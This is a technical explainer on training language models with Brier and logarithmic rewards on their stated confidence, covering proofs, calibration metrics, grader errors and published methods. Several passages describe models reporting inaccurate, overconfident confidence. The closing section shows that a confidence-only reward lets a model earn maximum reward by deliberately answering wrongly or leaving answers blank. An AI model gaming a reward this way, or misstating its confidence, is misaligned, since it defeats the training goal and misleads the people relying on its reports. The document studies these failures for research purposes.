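# Brier and logarithmic scores on stated confidence in reinforcement learning rewards

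## Stated confidence, correctness rewards and calibration

The Brier score and the logarithmic score are formulas for grading a probability once the outcome is known. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance, for example, the formula calculates a score from that forecast and whether it rained. Meteorologists and statisticians developed both formulas for human forecasters around 1950. Researchers now also use them to train large language models, the programs behind chatbots. After answering a question, the model writes a number for how likely its answer is to be right, and part of its reward in training depends on that number.

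Software that relies on a language model can use this number to choose which answers to accept and which to check or hand to another model. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the model also writes 0.95 after its mistakes, the software will accept those mistakes. Current models often do this. Rewarding honest numbers during training may help, but the main difficulty is that the reward can also change which answers the model learns to give.

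### One training step

Reinforcement learning improves a model by scoring its attempts and making the better ones more likely. A step begins with a question that has a reference answer, often a maths problem, and the model writes a response in a fixed format. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, instructed their model to reason, then give a short final answer, then a number between 0 and 1 to two decimal places, using tags so that a program could find each part. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, also had their model analyse its own uncertainty between the answer and the number. The final number is the *stated confidence*, q.

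A grader then compares the answer with the reference and returns the *correctness signal*, z, which is 1 if it marks the answer right and 0 if it marks it wrong. For maths, the grader of Wang and colleagues checks whether the answer and the reference are equivalent expressions. For most short factual answers, it compares the text, ignoring punctuation and capitalisation. For one quiz benchmark, a second language model acts as judge. Because a grader can occasionally mark an answer incorrectly, the *success probability*, p, is defined as the probability that the grader will mark a given answer right.

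The trainers compute a reward from z, and possibly also from q. When the reward is z alone, the method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It is the standard way to train models that reason at length before they answer.

What remains is to turn rewards into changes in the model. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text (a token), and so to every whole response. A policy-gradient method samples responses and adjusts the model's weights in the direction

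average of A × ∇ log π(response | question),

where π is the probability the model gives to the response, ∇ is the direction in the weights that raises its logarithm fastest, and A is the *advantage*: the reward minus a baseline. A positive advantage makes the response more likely next time and a negative one makes it less likely. The baseline represents how well the model could expect to do anyway. A reward of 1 on a question the model nearly always solves contains little news.

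Two methods dominate, and they differ mainly in how they obtain the baseline. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which trains a second estimator, the value function, to predict the expected reward. PPO also limits each update by removing the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has moved about 20% from its old value in the favoured direction.

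For a language model, the value function is typically another network of about the same size, which takes a lot of memory and compute. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which doesn't use a value function. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same question and uses their mean reward as the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 responses, while Wang and colleagues use groups of eight. Large groups are common because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a response's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group.

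### What a correctness reward leaves unpaid

Suppose a GRPO group has eight responses and three are right. With z as the reward, the mean is 0.375, so each right response gets an advantage of +0.625 and each wrong one gets −0.375. (GRPO also divides both by the group's standard deviation.) A right response with a careful derivation and q = 0.95 gets the same +0.625 as one that guesses between two candidates and ends with q = 0.5. A wrong response with q = 0.99 gets the same −0.375 as one with q = 0.05.

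Damani and colleagues note that declining to answer receives a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing with any chance of success yields a higher average reward than admitting ignorance.

On average, a correctness-only reward contributes nothing to the gradient on the confidence digits. Fan and colleagues note that standard GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so training does make the digits after a right answer more probable. These increases cancel on average because, as Wang and colleagues show, once the model has written everything before the number, the chance that the grader will return z = 1 is p, whichever digits come next. Training can still shift the stated confidence as a side effect, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the number, and the reward would not correct such a shift. In the correctness-only runs of Damani and colleagues,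 the researchers asked the model for a confidence only at evaluation, and it wrote none during training.

A model's habits from before this stage therefore matter a lot, and they strongly favor high confidence. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three open models before any confidence training. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and high confidence was just as common among wrong answers as among correct ones.

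### Measuring the stated numbers

Defining "overconfident" more exactly requires separating calibration from discrimination. A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so nine in ten of the answers it gives with q = 0.9 are right, and likewise for every other value of q. A model *discriminates* if it states higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A model can have either quality without the other.

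In a made-up set of ten answers, the model writes a confidence of 0.9 after five, four of which are right, and 0.6 after the other five, two of which are right. It gets six out of ten right overall.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups answers into bins by stated confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, and is ideally zero. Here the 0.9 bin has a gap of 0.1 and the 0.6 bin a gap of 0.2, and each holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.15.

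*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. The ten answers make 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 2. The AUROC is therefore (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. A perfect ranking would give 1, and confidence unrelated to correctness would give 0.5.

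The *mean Brier score* is the average of (q − z)², the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome z. For this set it is 0.225. Lower is better, and both qualities affect the score.

Now keep the answers as they are and change only the numbers the model writes after them:

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Mean Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on the first five, 0.6 on the rest | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.225 |
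| 0.6 on all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0.240 |
| 0.8 on the first five, 0.4 on the rest | 0 | 0.71 | 0.200 |
| 1.0 on all ten | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.400 |

The model in the second row writes its average accuracy after every answer. Its calibration error is exactly zero, as Wang and colleagues also note, but its numbers are useless for deciding which answers to check. A training method shown only to lower ECE may have done little more than teach the model to state its average accuracy. AUROC, by contrast, depends only on the order of the numbers, so it is the same for the first and third rows, although only the third is calibrated.

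The mean Brier score separates all four rows, and it puts the constant 0.6 slightly behind the miscalibrated but more informative numbers in the first. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, made the same comparison with ten rain forecasts. It rained on three of the ten occasions. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, whereas a constant forecast of 0.3 would have scored 0.42. (Brier's version adds up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his figures are twice what the formula above would give.)

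We can use these measures to see what correctness-only training does. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on maths problems with z as the reward. They then tested it on eight maths benchmarks and eight general ones that covered material outside the training domain.

| | Maths: right | Maths: ECE | General: right | General: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
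| Before training | 59.32% | 34.36 | 45.36% | 46.94 |
| After correctness-only training | 64.16% | 31.52 | 43.88% | 51.52 |

The ECE figures, in percentage points, are very large. A model that wrote 0.96 after every answer would get similar figures. On the general benchmarks, that would mean claiming near-certainty while getting more than half the questions wrong. The trained model's stated confidence does somewhat distinguish right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.73 on maths and 0.64 elsewhere, but not nearly enough to make up for how high it is.

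Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) write in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that correctness-only training makes models excessively confident in wrong answers. The figures for Qwen3-8B only partly support this. Most of the overconfidence was present before training. On maths, calibration error fell slightly as accuracy rose, but calibration worsened outside the training domain. Damani and colleagues had found the same split a year earlier with an older model. Correctness-only training seems to leave the existing overconfidence in place and spread it further, roughly as one would expect from a reward that does not depend on q.

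### The two formulas

Making the reward depend on q requires a *scoring rule*, a formula that scores a stated probability based on what then happens. The Brier score came from weather forecasting, where Brier wanted a verification system that forecasters could not game by stating something other than what they expected. The logarithmic score came from statistics. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces it to Good's *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992), which proposed a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates.

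Much of the literature writes these scores as penalties, to be kept low, as with the mean Brier score above. Reinforcement learning maximises reward, so in training they appear with the sign reversed:

- Brier term: −(q − z)²
- logarithmic term: ln q for a right answer, ln(1 − q) for a wrong one

For a stated confidence of q = 0.8, the Brier term is −0.04 if the answer is correct and −0.64 if it is wrong. The logarithmic term is −0.22 if the answer is correct and −1.61 if it is wrong. Both terms are *proper*, meaning that their expected value is highest when q equals p, the probability that the answer is correct.

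A convenient notation covers these terms and every other reward that depends on correctness and confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) defines a reward scheme as a pair of functions of the stated confidence, one for right answers and one for wrong. Call them f(q) and g(q). An answer with success probability p, stated with confidence q, then has the expected reward

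p · f(q) + (1 − p) · g(q).

| Reward | f(q), if right | g(q), if wrong | f(0.8) | g(0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Brier term alone | −(1 − q)² | −q² | −0.04 | −0.64 |
| Logarithmic term alone | ln q | ln(1 − q) | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| z plus Brier term | 1 − (1 − q)² | −q² | 0.96 | −0.64 |

For z alone, the expected reward is p, regardless of q. The last row is the reward that Damani and colleagues use. It is the simplest example of a *combined reward*, which adds a scoring rule on the stated confidence to a reward for being correct. Trainers can adjust the weight of the scoring rule. The two scoring rules differ most after a confident mistake. As q approaches 1, the Brier term for a wrong answer approaches −1, while the logarithmic term falls without limit.

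## Why the two scores reward honest confidence, and confidence in what

Suppose the model has already written its answer and only has to choose its stated confidence, q. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) treats the finished answer as a fixed input and trains only the confidence that follows it. In many other methods, training can also change the answer, which raises other problems. When the answer is fixed, p is fixed too, and the best q is the one with the highest expected reward, p · f(q) + (1 − p) · g(q).

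### The two proofs

For the Brier term, the expected payment is −p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². Multiplying this out gives −q² + 2pq − p, which is the same as

−(q − p)² − p(1 − p).

Only the first part depends on q. It is zero when q = p and negative otherwise, so the expected payment is highest when q equals the true success probability.

For the logarithmic term, the expected payment is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope as q increases is

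p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (p − q) / (q(1 − q)).

The denominator is positive for any q between 0 and 1, so the sign of the slope depends only on p − q. The expected reward rises until q reaches p and falls after that. Bani-Harouni and colleagues prove the same result by finding where the slope is zero and showing that the curve bends downward everywhere.

For an answer with p = 0.7, the expected payments look like this:

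| Stated confidence | Brier term | Logarithmic term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | −0.25 | −0.76 |
| 1.0 | −0.30 | −∞ |

Both terms are *strictly proper*, meaning that no other number does as well as the honest one. A reward of z alone is proper only in the weaker sense that no q beats q = p, since every q does equally well.

Adding a fixed reward for a right answer doesn't change which stated confidence q maximizes the expected reward. It raises the expected reward by the same amount at every q, as Damani and colleagues show in the first half of their proof. A combined reward therefore still encourages honest confidence, whatever the weight on correctness, as long as the answer stays fixed.

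Tan, Lin and colleagues, in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, derive a more general form. For any proper reward with smooth f and g, the slope of the expected payment is (p − q) · w(q), where

w(q) = f′(q)/(1 − q) = −g′(q)/q.

The slopes of the two rewards are f′ and g′, and w(q) is a weight that must not be negative if the reward is to rise with confidence for right answers and fall for wrong ones. The weight is 2 for the Brier term and 1/(q(1 − q)) for the logarithmic term. Both scores therefore push confidence in the same direction but with different strength, and the logarithmic score pushes much harder when q is near 0 or 1.

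The formula also gives a quick test for other rewards. Raising q slightly has to raise the reward for a right answer by (1 − q)/q times as much as it lowers the reward for a wrong one. At q = 0.8, the gain has to be a quarter of the loss. An answer with p = 0.8 is right four times as often as it is wrong, so the gains and losses cancel on average when q = p.

### Rewards that pass a glance and fail the test

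The obvious way to reward accurate confidence, penalizing the unsquared distance between q and z, fails the test above except at q = 0.5. This reward, −|q − z|, equals q − 1 for a right answer and −q for a wrong one. Raising q therefore increases the reward for a right answer and decreases it for a wrong one by the same amount, but the test requires equal amounts only at q = 0.5.

The expected payment is

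p(q − 1) − (1 − p)q = (2p − 1)q − p.

This average reward is a straight line in q, so it is highest at one end. If p is above 0.5, the model does best to state 1, and if p is below 0.5, it does best to state 0. With p = 0.6, honestly stating 0.6 gives an average reward of −0.48, while stating 1 gives −0.40. A model that fully optimised this reward would only say that its answer was certainly right or certainly wrong.

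Ma and colleagues use an absolute difference in their own method, but they compare the stated confidence with both the single outcome z and the fraction of right answers in the whole GRPO group. If the group fraction is 0.375, the best number to state is 0.375, so the pull towards 0 and 1 mostly goes away. Some of it remains because the model has to state its number before the group's result is known, and the best guess under an absolute difference is the median result. For example, if the model solves a question 5% of the time, there is a 66% chance that no response in a group of eight is right, so the median is 0 and the model does best to state 0. Tan and colleagues accordingly class the method as not proper, although larger groups shrink the error.

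Two earlier methods have a similar weakness in a different setting. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the grader is replaced by a *reward model*, a network that learns to score responses from pairs in which people preferred one response to the other. Leng and colleagues added a stated confidence to the responses in such pairs, either a random high number (7 to 10) or a random low one (0 to 3), and compared the scores. The reward models consistently scored the same response higher when the number was high, even if people had rejected that response. Training against such a reward teaches a model to state high confidence in every answer.

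Their first remedy, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. Each training example contains a chosen response and a rejected one, both with a high and a low confidence attached. The training minimises

−ln σ(R(chosen, high) − R(chosen, low)) − ln σ(R(rejected, low) − R(rejected, high)),

where R is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The reward model learns to score high confidence above low for good responses, and low above high for bad ones.

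The formula fixes only the order of the rewards. The Brier term has this order, but so does −|q − z|, and the formula doesn't enforce the ratio (1 − q)/q that honest confidence requires. It also never compares two high confidence levels, so it doesn't train the reward model to distinguish a justified 8 from an unjustified 10.

PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score afterwards. It removes the confidence from the response, obtains a score r for what remains, and pays

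r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5),

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 and m is a running average of recent scores. Responses that score above the average earn more with high confidence, and responses below it earn more with low confidence. For any given response the payment is again a straight line in s, so the best choice is 1 if the model expects to beat the average and 0 if it doesn't. The resemblance to the absolute difference is in fact exact in one case. If r is the correctness signal z and the average is 0.5, the formula becomes z − |s − z| + 0.5.

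Both methods still improved calibration in Leng and colleagues' experiments. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Llama3-8B had a calibration error of 0.173 after ordinary PPO when it answered without first writing out its reasoning. PPO-M lowered this to 0.121 and PPO-C to 0.046. But the AUROC stayed between 0.56 and 0.58, little better than chance. The methods seem to have lowered confidence generally more than they improved the model's ability to tell which answers were wrong. Only a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for a confidence, and training probably stopped far short of the extremes that the formula favours.

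Bani-Harouni and colleagues later included both methods in a comparison on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions. They measured calibration errors of 0.326 for PPO-M and 0.361 for PPO-C, against 0.346 for a model simply asked for its confidence. The comparison is somewhat unfair to both methods, because their main advantage is that they need no reference answers and so work on open-ended conversation, where no grader can return a z.

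### What a misstatement costs

A proper score makes honesty the best policy, but how much a model loses by departing from it depends on the score. The loss is the expected payment at q = p minus the expected payment at the q that the model actually states. For the Brier term, the derivation above gives it directly:

(q − p)².

For the logarithmic term it is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

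which is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) gives the same two losses for weather forecasts.

| True probability | Stated confidence | Loss under Brier | Loss under log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.010 | 0.037 |
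| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.0081 | 0.144 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.00008 | 0.014 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.010 | infinite |

Trainers can multiply either score by any weight, so only comparisons within a column mean much. Under the Brier score, stating 0.999 when the true probability is 0.99 loses less than 1% as much expected reward as stating 0.6 when the true probability is 0.5. Under the logarithmic score, it loses 69% as much.

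Which score is more sensible depends on how the stated confidence is used. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 changes the claimed error rate from one in a hundred to one in a thousand. A tenfold mistake of that kind would cause problems in software that accepts thousands of answers without checking them, but would make no difference in software that only uses the confidence to send answers below 0.8 to a person.

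The size of the loss also affects how well training can correct the mistake. At p = 0.99, rewards vary widely between responses because an occasional wrong answer loses far more than a right one. With the Brier term, a difference of 0.00008 in average reward would equal its standard error only after well over a million responses. With the logarithmic term, about a thousand responses would be enough. The Brier term is strictly proper even at the ends of the scale, but its incentive there is so weak that it may have no effect in a training run of ordinary length.

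The two scores also differ in how they treat overconfidence and underconfidence. When the true probability is 0.9, Brier penalises stating 0.8 and stating 1.0 equally, while the logarithmic score penalises stating 1.0 more. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) finds more generally that, among equally calibrated forecasts, the logarithmic score favours the one with the higher entropy, which for two outcomes is the one closer to fifty-fifty.

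### Scales with only a few values

So far q could be any number between 0 and 1, but a model usually chooses from a short list of values. Bani-Harouni and colleagues ask the model for a whole number from 0 to 10, which they divide by 10. Since ln 0 is minus infinity, they treat 0 as 0.001 and 10 as 0.999.

Consider an answer with p = 0.04 on this scale. Neither neighbouring value, 0 or 1, is exactly honest. Under Brier, the loss is the squared distance, so the nearer value always wins, and the model should state 0. Under the logarithmic score, the expected payments are

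- stating 0: 0.04 · ln 0.001 + 0.96 · ln 0.999 = −0.277
- stating 1: 0.04 · ln 0.1 + 0.96 · ln 0.9 = −0.193

so the model should state 1. The 4% of cases in which the answer turns out to be right cost so much at 0.001 that they outweigh the small gain in the other 96%.

Under the logarithmic score, stating 0 is the best choice only when p is below about 0.022, compared with about 0.05 under Brier. Similarly, the model should state 10 only when p is above 0.978. A model with a 97% chance of being right on every question would therefore get the highest expected reward under the logarithmic score by always stating 9, and would show a calibration error of 0.07. A reader might mistake this error for a failure of training, but stating 9 is optimal given the scale and the score. In the middle of the scale, the best answer changes at almost the same values of p under both scores.

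Tan and colleagues prove a limit on this effect. If a reward is proper, and it rises with confidence for right answers and falls with confidence for wrong ones, then one of p's two neighbours, the nearest available values below and above it, is always optimal. The slope formula implies that the expected reward rises until stated confidence reaches p and falls after that, so a value further from p can't do better than the neighbour on the same side. The closer neighbour isn't always the better one, as the example with p = 0.04 shows.

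A finer scale nearly eliminates the issue. Tan and colleagues convert a whole number k from 0 to 100 into (k + 0.5)/101 in their experiments. The values run from about 0.005 to 0.995, which avoids the logarithm of zero without clipping. Rounding to this scale reduces expected reward under Brier by at most 0.000025, compared with 0.0025 on the scale from 0 to 10.

### What the probability refers to

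The proofs treat p as a given number, but it is not obvious that a finished answer has a probability of being right. If the reference is 42 and the model has written 41, the answer is certainly wrong. Damani and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that once the answer exists, its objective probability of being right is either 0 or 1, though a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain about which. Bani-Harouni and colleagues define "epistemic probability" as the likelihood of being right given the model's internal state of knowledge, and point out that it isn't directly observable.

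So p is the chance that the grader will mark the answer right, given the information available to the model when it writes the number. This chance has a concrete meaning in training because the reward accumulates over many responses. Imagine 100 answers that the model can't tell apart, 70 of which are right. The model can't get the highest possible Brier score by stating 1 after the right answers and 0 after the others, because it has to treat all 100 alike. The best single number is 0.7, which gives an average score of −0.21.

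Now suppose the model learns to check its work by substituting the result back into the problem, and this splits the answers into two groups of 50, with 48 right in one and 22 right in the other. The honest confidences become 0.96 and 0.44. The average reward rises to −0.14 under the Brier score, and from −0.61 to −0.43 under the logarithmic score. None of the answers has changed, and the model was perfectly calibrated before and after.

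This gain comes from the part of the expected reward that does not contain q, which is −p(1 − p) for Brier. Waghmare and Ziegel call the negative of this part the entropy of the score. For the logarithmic score, it is the Shannon entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty in information theory. Both scores therefore reward a model for finding out more about its own answers and for reporting honestly what it finds. A reward that only measured calibration would give the model no reason to find out more, since always stating 0.7 already satisfies such a reward.

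The phrase "everything the model can tell" includes the particular answer and the reasoning that led to it. The group average that Ma and colleagues use is the same for every answer in the group. If three of eight answers are right, it is 0.375 for both a careful derivation and a guess. A model trained only on this average would learn to state how often it solves the question, and would give the same confidence to its right and wrong answers to that question. Ma and colleagues chose the average because it is a less noisy estimate, with variance inversely proportional to the group size, and they keep the individual outcome as a second signal.

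A single confidence score for the whole question is enough to decide which questions to pass to a stronger model, but it doesn't help choose the best of several answers to the same question.

### When the grader makes mistakes

The definition of p refers to the grader's verdict, and graders make mistakes. Let t be the probability that the answer really is right, b the share of right answers that the grader marks wrong, and a the share of wrong answers that it marks right. An answer can earn z = 1 in two ways: it is right and the grader accepts it, or it is wrong and the grader accepts it anyway. The reward is therefore highest at

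q = p = t(1 − b) + (1 − t)a.

With t = 0.9, b = 0.1 and a = 0.05, this is 0.81 + 0.005 = 0.815. A model that is really right 90% of the time maximizes its expected reward by stating 81.5%. This holds for both scores because both are proper with respect to the z they receive.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies on grading errors, use the same relation to describe how mistakes distort a correctness reward. They also collect measured error rates. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model acting as the judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Putting these rates into the formula gives the confidence that each grader would teach:

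| Really right with probability | Rule-based checker | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

The rule-based checker lowers every confidence by about a tenth. The judge distorts confidence more, compressing the whole range to between 0.34 and 0.84. The model would maximize its expected reward by stating a confidence of more than a third in an answer that is almost certainly wrong.

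The formula assumes that the grader has one error rate for all right answers and another for all wrong answers. If both rates are known, computing t = (q − a)/(1 − a − b) undoes the distortion. Real graders' error rates are less uniform. Gupta and Joshi report that one verifier that works without a reference answer rejected 49.0% of right answers to the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% to the easiest. Confidence trained on such verdicts would be too low on hard problems, and applying the same correction to every problem would not fix it.

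Some grading mistakes also follow a pattern that the model can learn. Bani-Harouni and colleagues count a quiz answer as right if its word overlap with the reference gives an F1 score above 0.5. (F1 combines the share of the answer's words found in the reference with the share of the reference's words found in the answer.) If the reference were "George Washington Carver", the answer "George Washington" would score 0.8 and count as right, although it names a different man. A model could learn that partial names tend to pass, and its honest confidence would then depend partly on how the grader marks such answers.

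Removing the questions that a grader handles badly is simpler than correcting the numbers. Damani and colleagues started from Big-Math, a collection of more than 250,000 problems, and found that grading noise could be significant and make training unstable. They kept only problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly. They also dropped problems that another model, LLaMA-8B, solved more than 70% of the time, which left 15,000. Their stated concern was stability, but the filter also keeps a and b near zero, so the stated confidence stays close to the probability of actually being right. However, the model gets no practice at judging proofs, expressions or other answers that are harder to check.

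The usual measurements would not reveal the distortion. If the same grader marks the test answers, a model that states 0.815 will be marked right 81.5% of the time and show a calibration error of zero, although it is actually right 90% of the time. Changing the grader between training and testing can instead make an honest model look miscalibrated. Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA, a set of questions about short texts, and counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference exactly. For several of the other test sets, they used a language model as the judge. Some of the calibration error they measured outside the training domain may therefore come from the change of grader.

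## Rewards that score only the confidence

A trainer can use a scoring rule as the whole reward, with nothing extra for a right answer. The proofs above apply directly if training can change only the stated confidence, but if it can also change the answer, a deliberately wrong answer often gets the highest reward.

### Freezing the answer

Bani-Harouni and colleagues train only the confidence. Their method, Rewarding Doubt, first appeared in March 2025, and they published it at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2026. One training step goes as follows:

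1. The model reads a question and writes an answer. Generation stops at the word "Confidence".
2. The question and the answer go back into the model as fixed input, and the model adds a whole number from 0 to 10.
3. A grader marks the answer, and a formula turns the mark and the number into a reward.
4. PPO adjusts the weights so that a number that earned more than expected becomes more likely after that question and answer.

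The effect of freezing is easiest to see in the policy gradient. The log-probability of a response has two parts:

log π(response | question) = log π(answer | question) + log π(confidence | question, answer).

Ordinary training multiplies the gradients for both the answer and the confidence rating by the advantage, so a high reward makes both more likely. Rewarding Doubt uses only the gradient for the rating. If the model gives a wrong answer and rates its confidence 1 out of 10, the reward is high. The update then makes a rating of 1 more likely after that answer, without making the answer itself more likely.

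*Masking* has the same effect. The model writes the whole response in one go, and the trainers leave the answer's tokens out of the update. With either technique, the answers can still drift because the same weights produce both the answer and the stated confidence. But the reward no longer pushes the answers in any particular direction. Bani-Harouni and colleagues also limited this drift by training only a small set of added weights, about 42 million compared with the model's 8 billion.

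### The clipped reward

The reward is the logarithmic term, with q kept between 0.001 and 0.999. Bani-Harouni and colleagues describe this limit correctly in words, but their printed formula doesn't quite match. For a wrong answer, it takes the logarithm of 1 − q or 0.999, whichever is smaller. At q = 1 that is still ln 0, so a wrong answer stated with complete confidence gets an infinite penalty. Limiting q itself keeps the penalty finite.

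They then rescale the reward to run from −1 to 1. If the rescaling is linear, the rewards are:

| Stated number | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| 9 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

Linear rescaling doesn't change which number is best for a given p, but it shows how much of the range the last step takes up. Moving from 9 to 10 gains 0.03 if the answer is right and loses 1.33 if it is wrong.

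The full reward has two more parts. A response in the wrong format gets −3, and a right answer gets a bonus of 0.25. The researchers added the bonus because a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would otherwise earn as much as a right answer with a confidence of 10, and they worried that the model might exploit this.

### Results on quiz questions

The main experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and the questions in TriviaQA without their supporting documents. Before training, the model almost always stated 8 or more, although it answered only 63% of the questions correctly. After training, its numbers covered a much wider range. Bani-Harouni and colleagues compared the result with several other ways of getting a confidence from the same model:

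| Method | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the untrained model | 0.346 | 0.586 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.316 | 0.780 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.113 | 0.821 |
| Trained probe | 0.019 | 0.817 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.023 | 0.859 |

Accuracy stayed the same, at 63.1% before and after.

The *trained probe* is a small separate network trained to predict whether an answer is right from the language model's internal activations, here at the 24th layer. Its calibration error is slightly lower than Rewarding Doubt's, but it is worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The probe's success suggests that the model already contained most of the information needed to judge its answers. Even the token probabilities, which need no training, have an AUROC of 0.78. Rewarding Doubt seems mainly to have taught the model to express this information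 in its stated confidence.

The difference between the two trained methods is larger on questions unlike those in training. The researchers tested both, without further training, on CommonsenseQA and on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions:

| Method | CommonsenseQA: error | CommonsenseQA: AUROC | MedQA: error | MedQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the untrained model | 0.282 | 0.543 | 0.448 | 0.508 |
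| Trained probe | 0.482 | 0.537 | 0.210 | 0.551 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.293 | 0.639 | 0.115 | 0.665 |

Rewarding Doubt reduced the calibration error by about three quarters on MedQA, but the error rose slightly on CommonsenseQA. Bani-Harouni and colleagues attribute the rise to the measure, since a model can get a low calibration error by always stating the same confidence. The higher AUROC means that the stated confidences became more useful for ranking answers, but with an error of 0.29 they are still far too inaccurate for software to take at face value. Llama also seems to have been a favourable case, as the method calibrated Qwen and Gemma models less well.

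The method also works for questions with several right answers. In QAMPARI, a question might ask for all the films by a certain director. The model lists its answers, and the researchers turn each answer into a separate training example, with all the text before its stated confidence as fixed input. Training on this task lowered the calibration error from 0.532 to 0.106. A model trained only on single answers reached 0.178 on the same task, so it carried over much of what it had learned.

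Some runs failed differently, with the model settling on the same confidence for every answer. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suspect unstable training was the cause. A constant confidence near the average accuracy gets a much higher reward than constant overconfidence, so training may easily get stuck there.

### An earlier method with a Brier reward

*SaySelf* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had already used a Brier-based reward. In its method, the model first learns to imitate examples in a supervised stage and is then trained with reinforcement learning.

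To build the examples, they sampled 100 responses to each of 90,000 questions from HotpotQA and grouped similar responses together. They dropped every question for which no group had the right answer. For the rest, they used a correct response as the example to imitate and set its confidence by the size of its group, so a group of 40 responses gave a confidence of 4 out of 10. GPT-4 compared the groups and wrote a short explanation of what the model was unsure about, which became part of the example.

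The reinforcement learning stage used PPO with the reward

1 − 2(z − q)².

This reward is twice the Brier term plus 1, so it ranges from −1 to 1, and its expected value is still highest when the stated confidence equals the probability of being correct. The model writes a response, an explanation and a confidence, and Xu and colleagues describe no freezing or masking. They write that the reward ties the update to both the accuracy of the response and the confidence level, so the reward as described can change the answers as well as the confidence.

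Mistral-7B had a higher AUROC on all six test sets with the reinforcement learning stage than without it. AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.72 on HotpotQA, the set used for training, and from 0.59 to 0.73 on HaluEval, which tests whether models recognise made-up information. Accuracy fell from 37.1% to 35.9% on HotpotQA, rose by six or seven points on two other sets, and changed by less than two points on the remaining three.

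The calibration figures are harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues report an "ECE" that fell from 0.370 to 0.356 on HotpotQA, but their formula averages |z − q| over single responses without binning them. This is the absolute difference from the previous section, and it has the same weakness as a measurement that it has as a reward: a perfectly calibrated model scores poorly unless it is nearly certain about everything. At an accuracy of 35.9%, a model that wrote 0 after every answer would get 0.359, close to the reported 0.356. The AUROC figures are therefore better evidence that the method worked.

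### When training can change the answer

In all these rewards, a wrong answer with q = 0 earns the maximum. To see how much this matters, suppose the model always states its true success probability. Its expected reward then depends only on p:

| Success probability | Brier term | SaySelf reward | Logarithmic term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.58 | −0.61 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
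| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.58 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.82 | −0.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The columns are symmetric, so a model earns as much for an answer that is certain to be wrong as for one that is certain to be right, and it earns least when it is unsure. But an answer that is certain to be wrong is much easier to produce. On a hard maths problem, the model may be unable to raise p to 1 however hard it tries, but it can bring p down to 0 immediately by leaving the answer blank.

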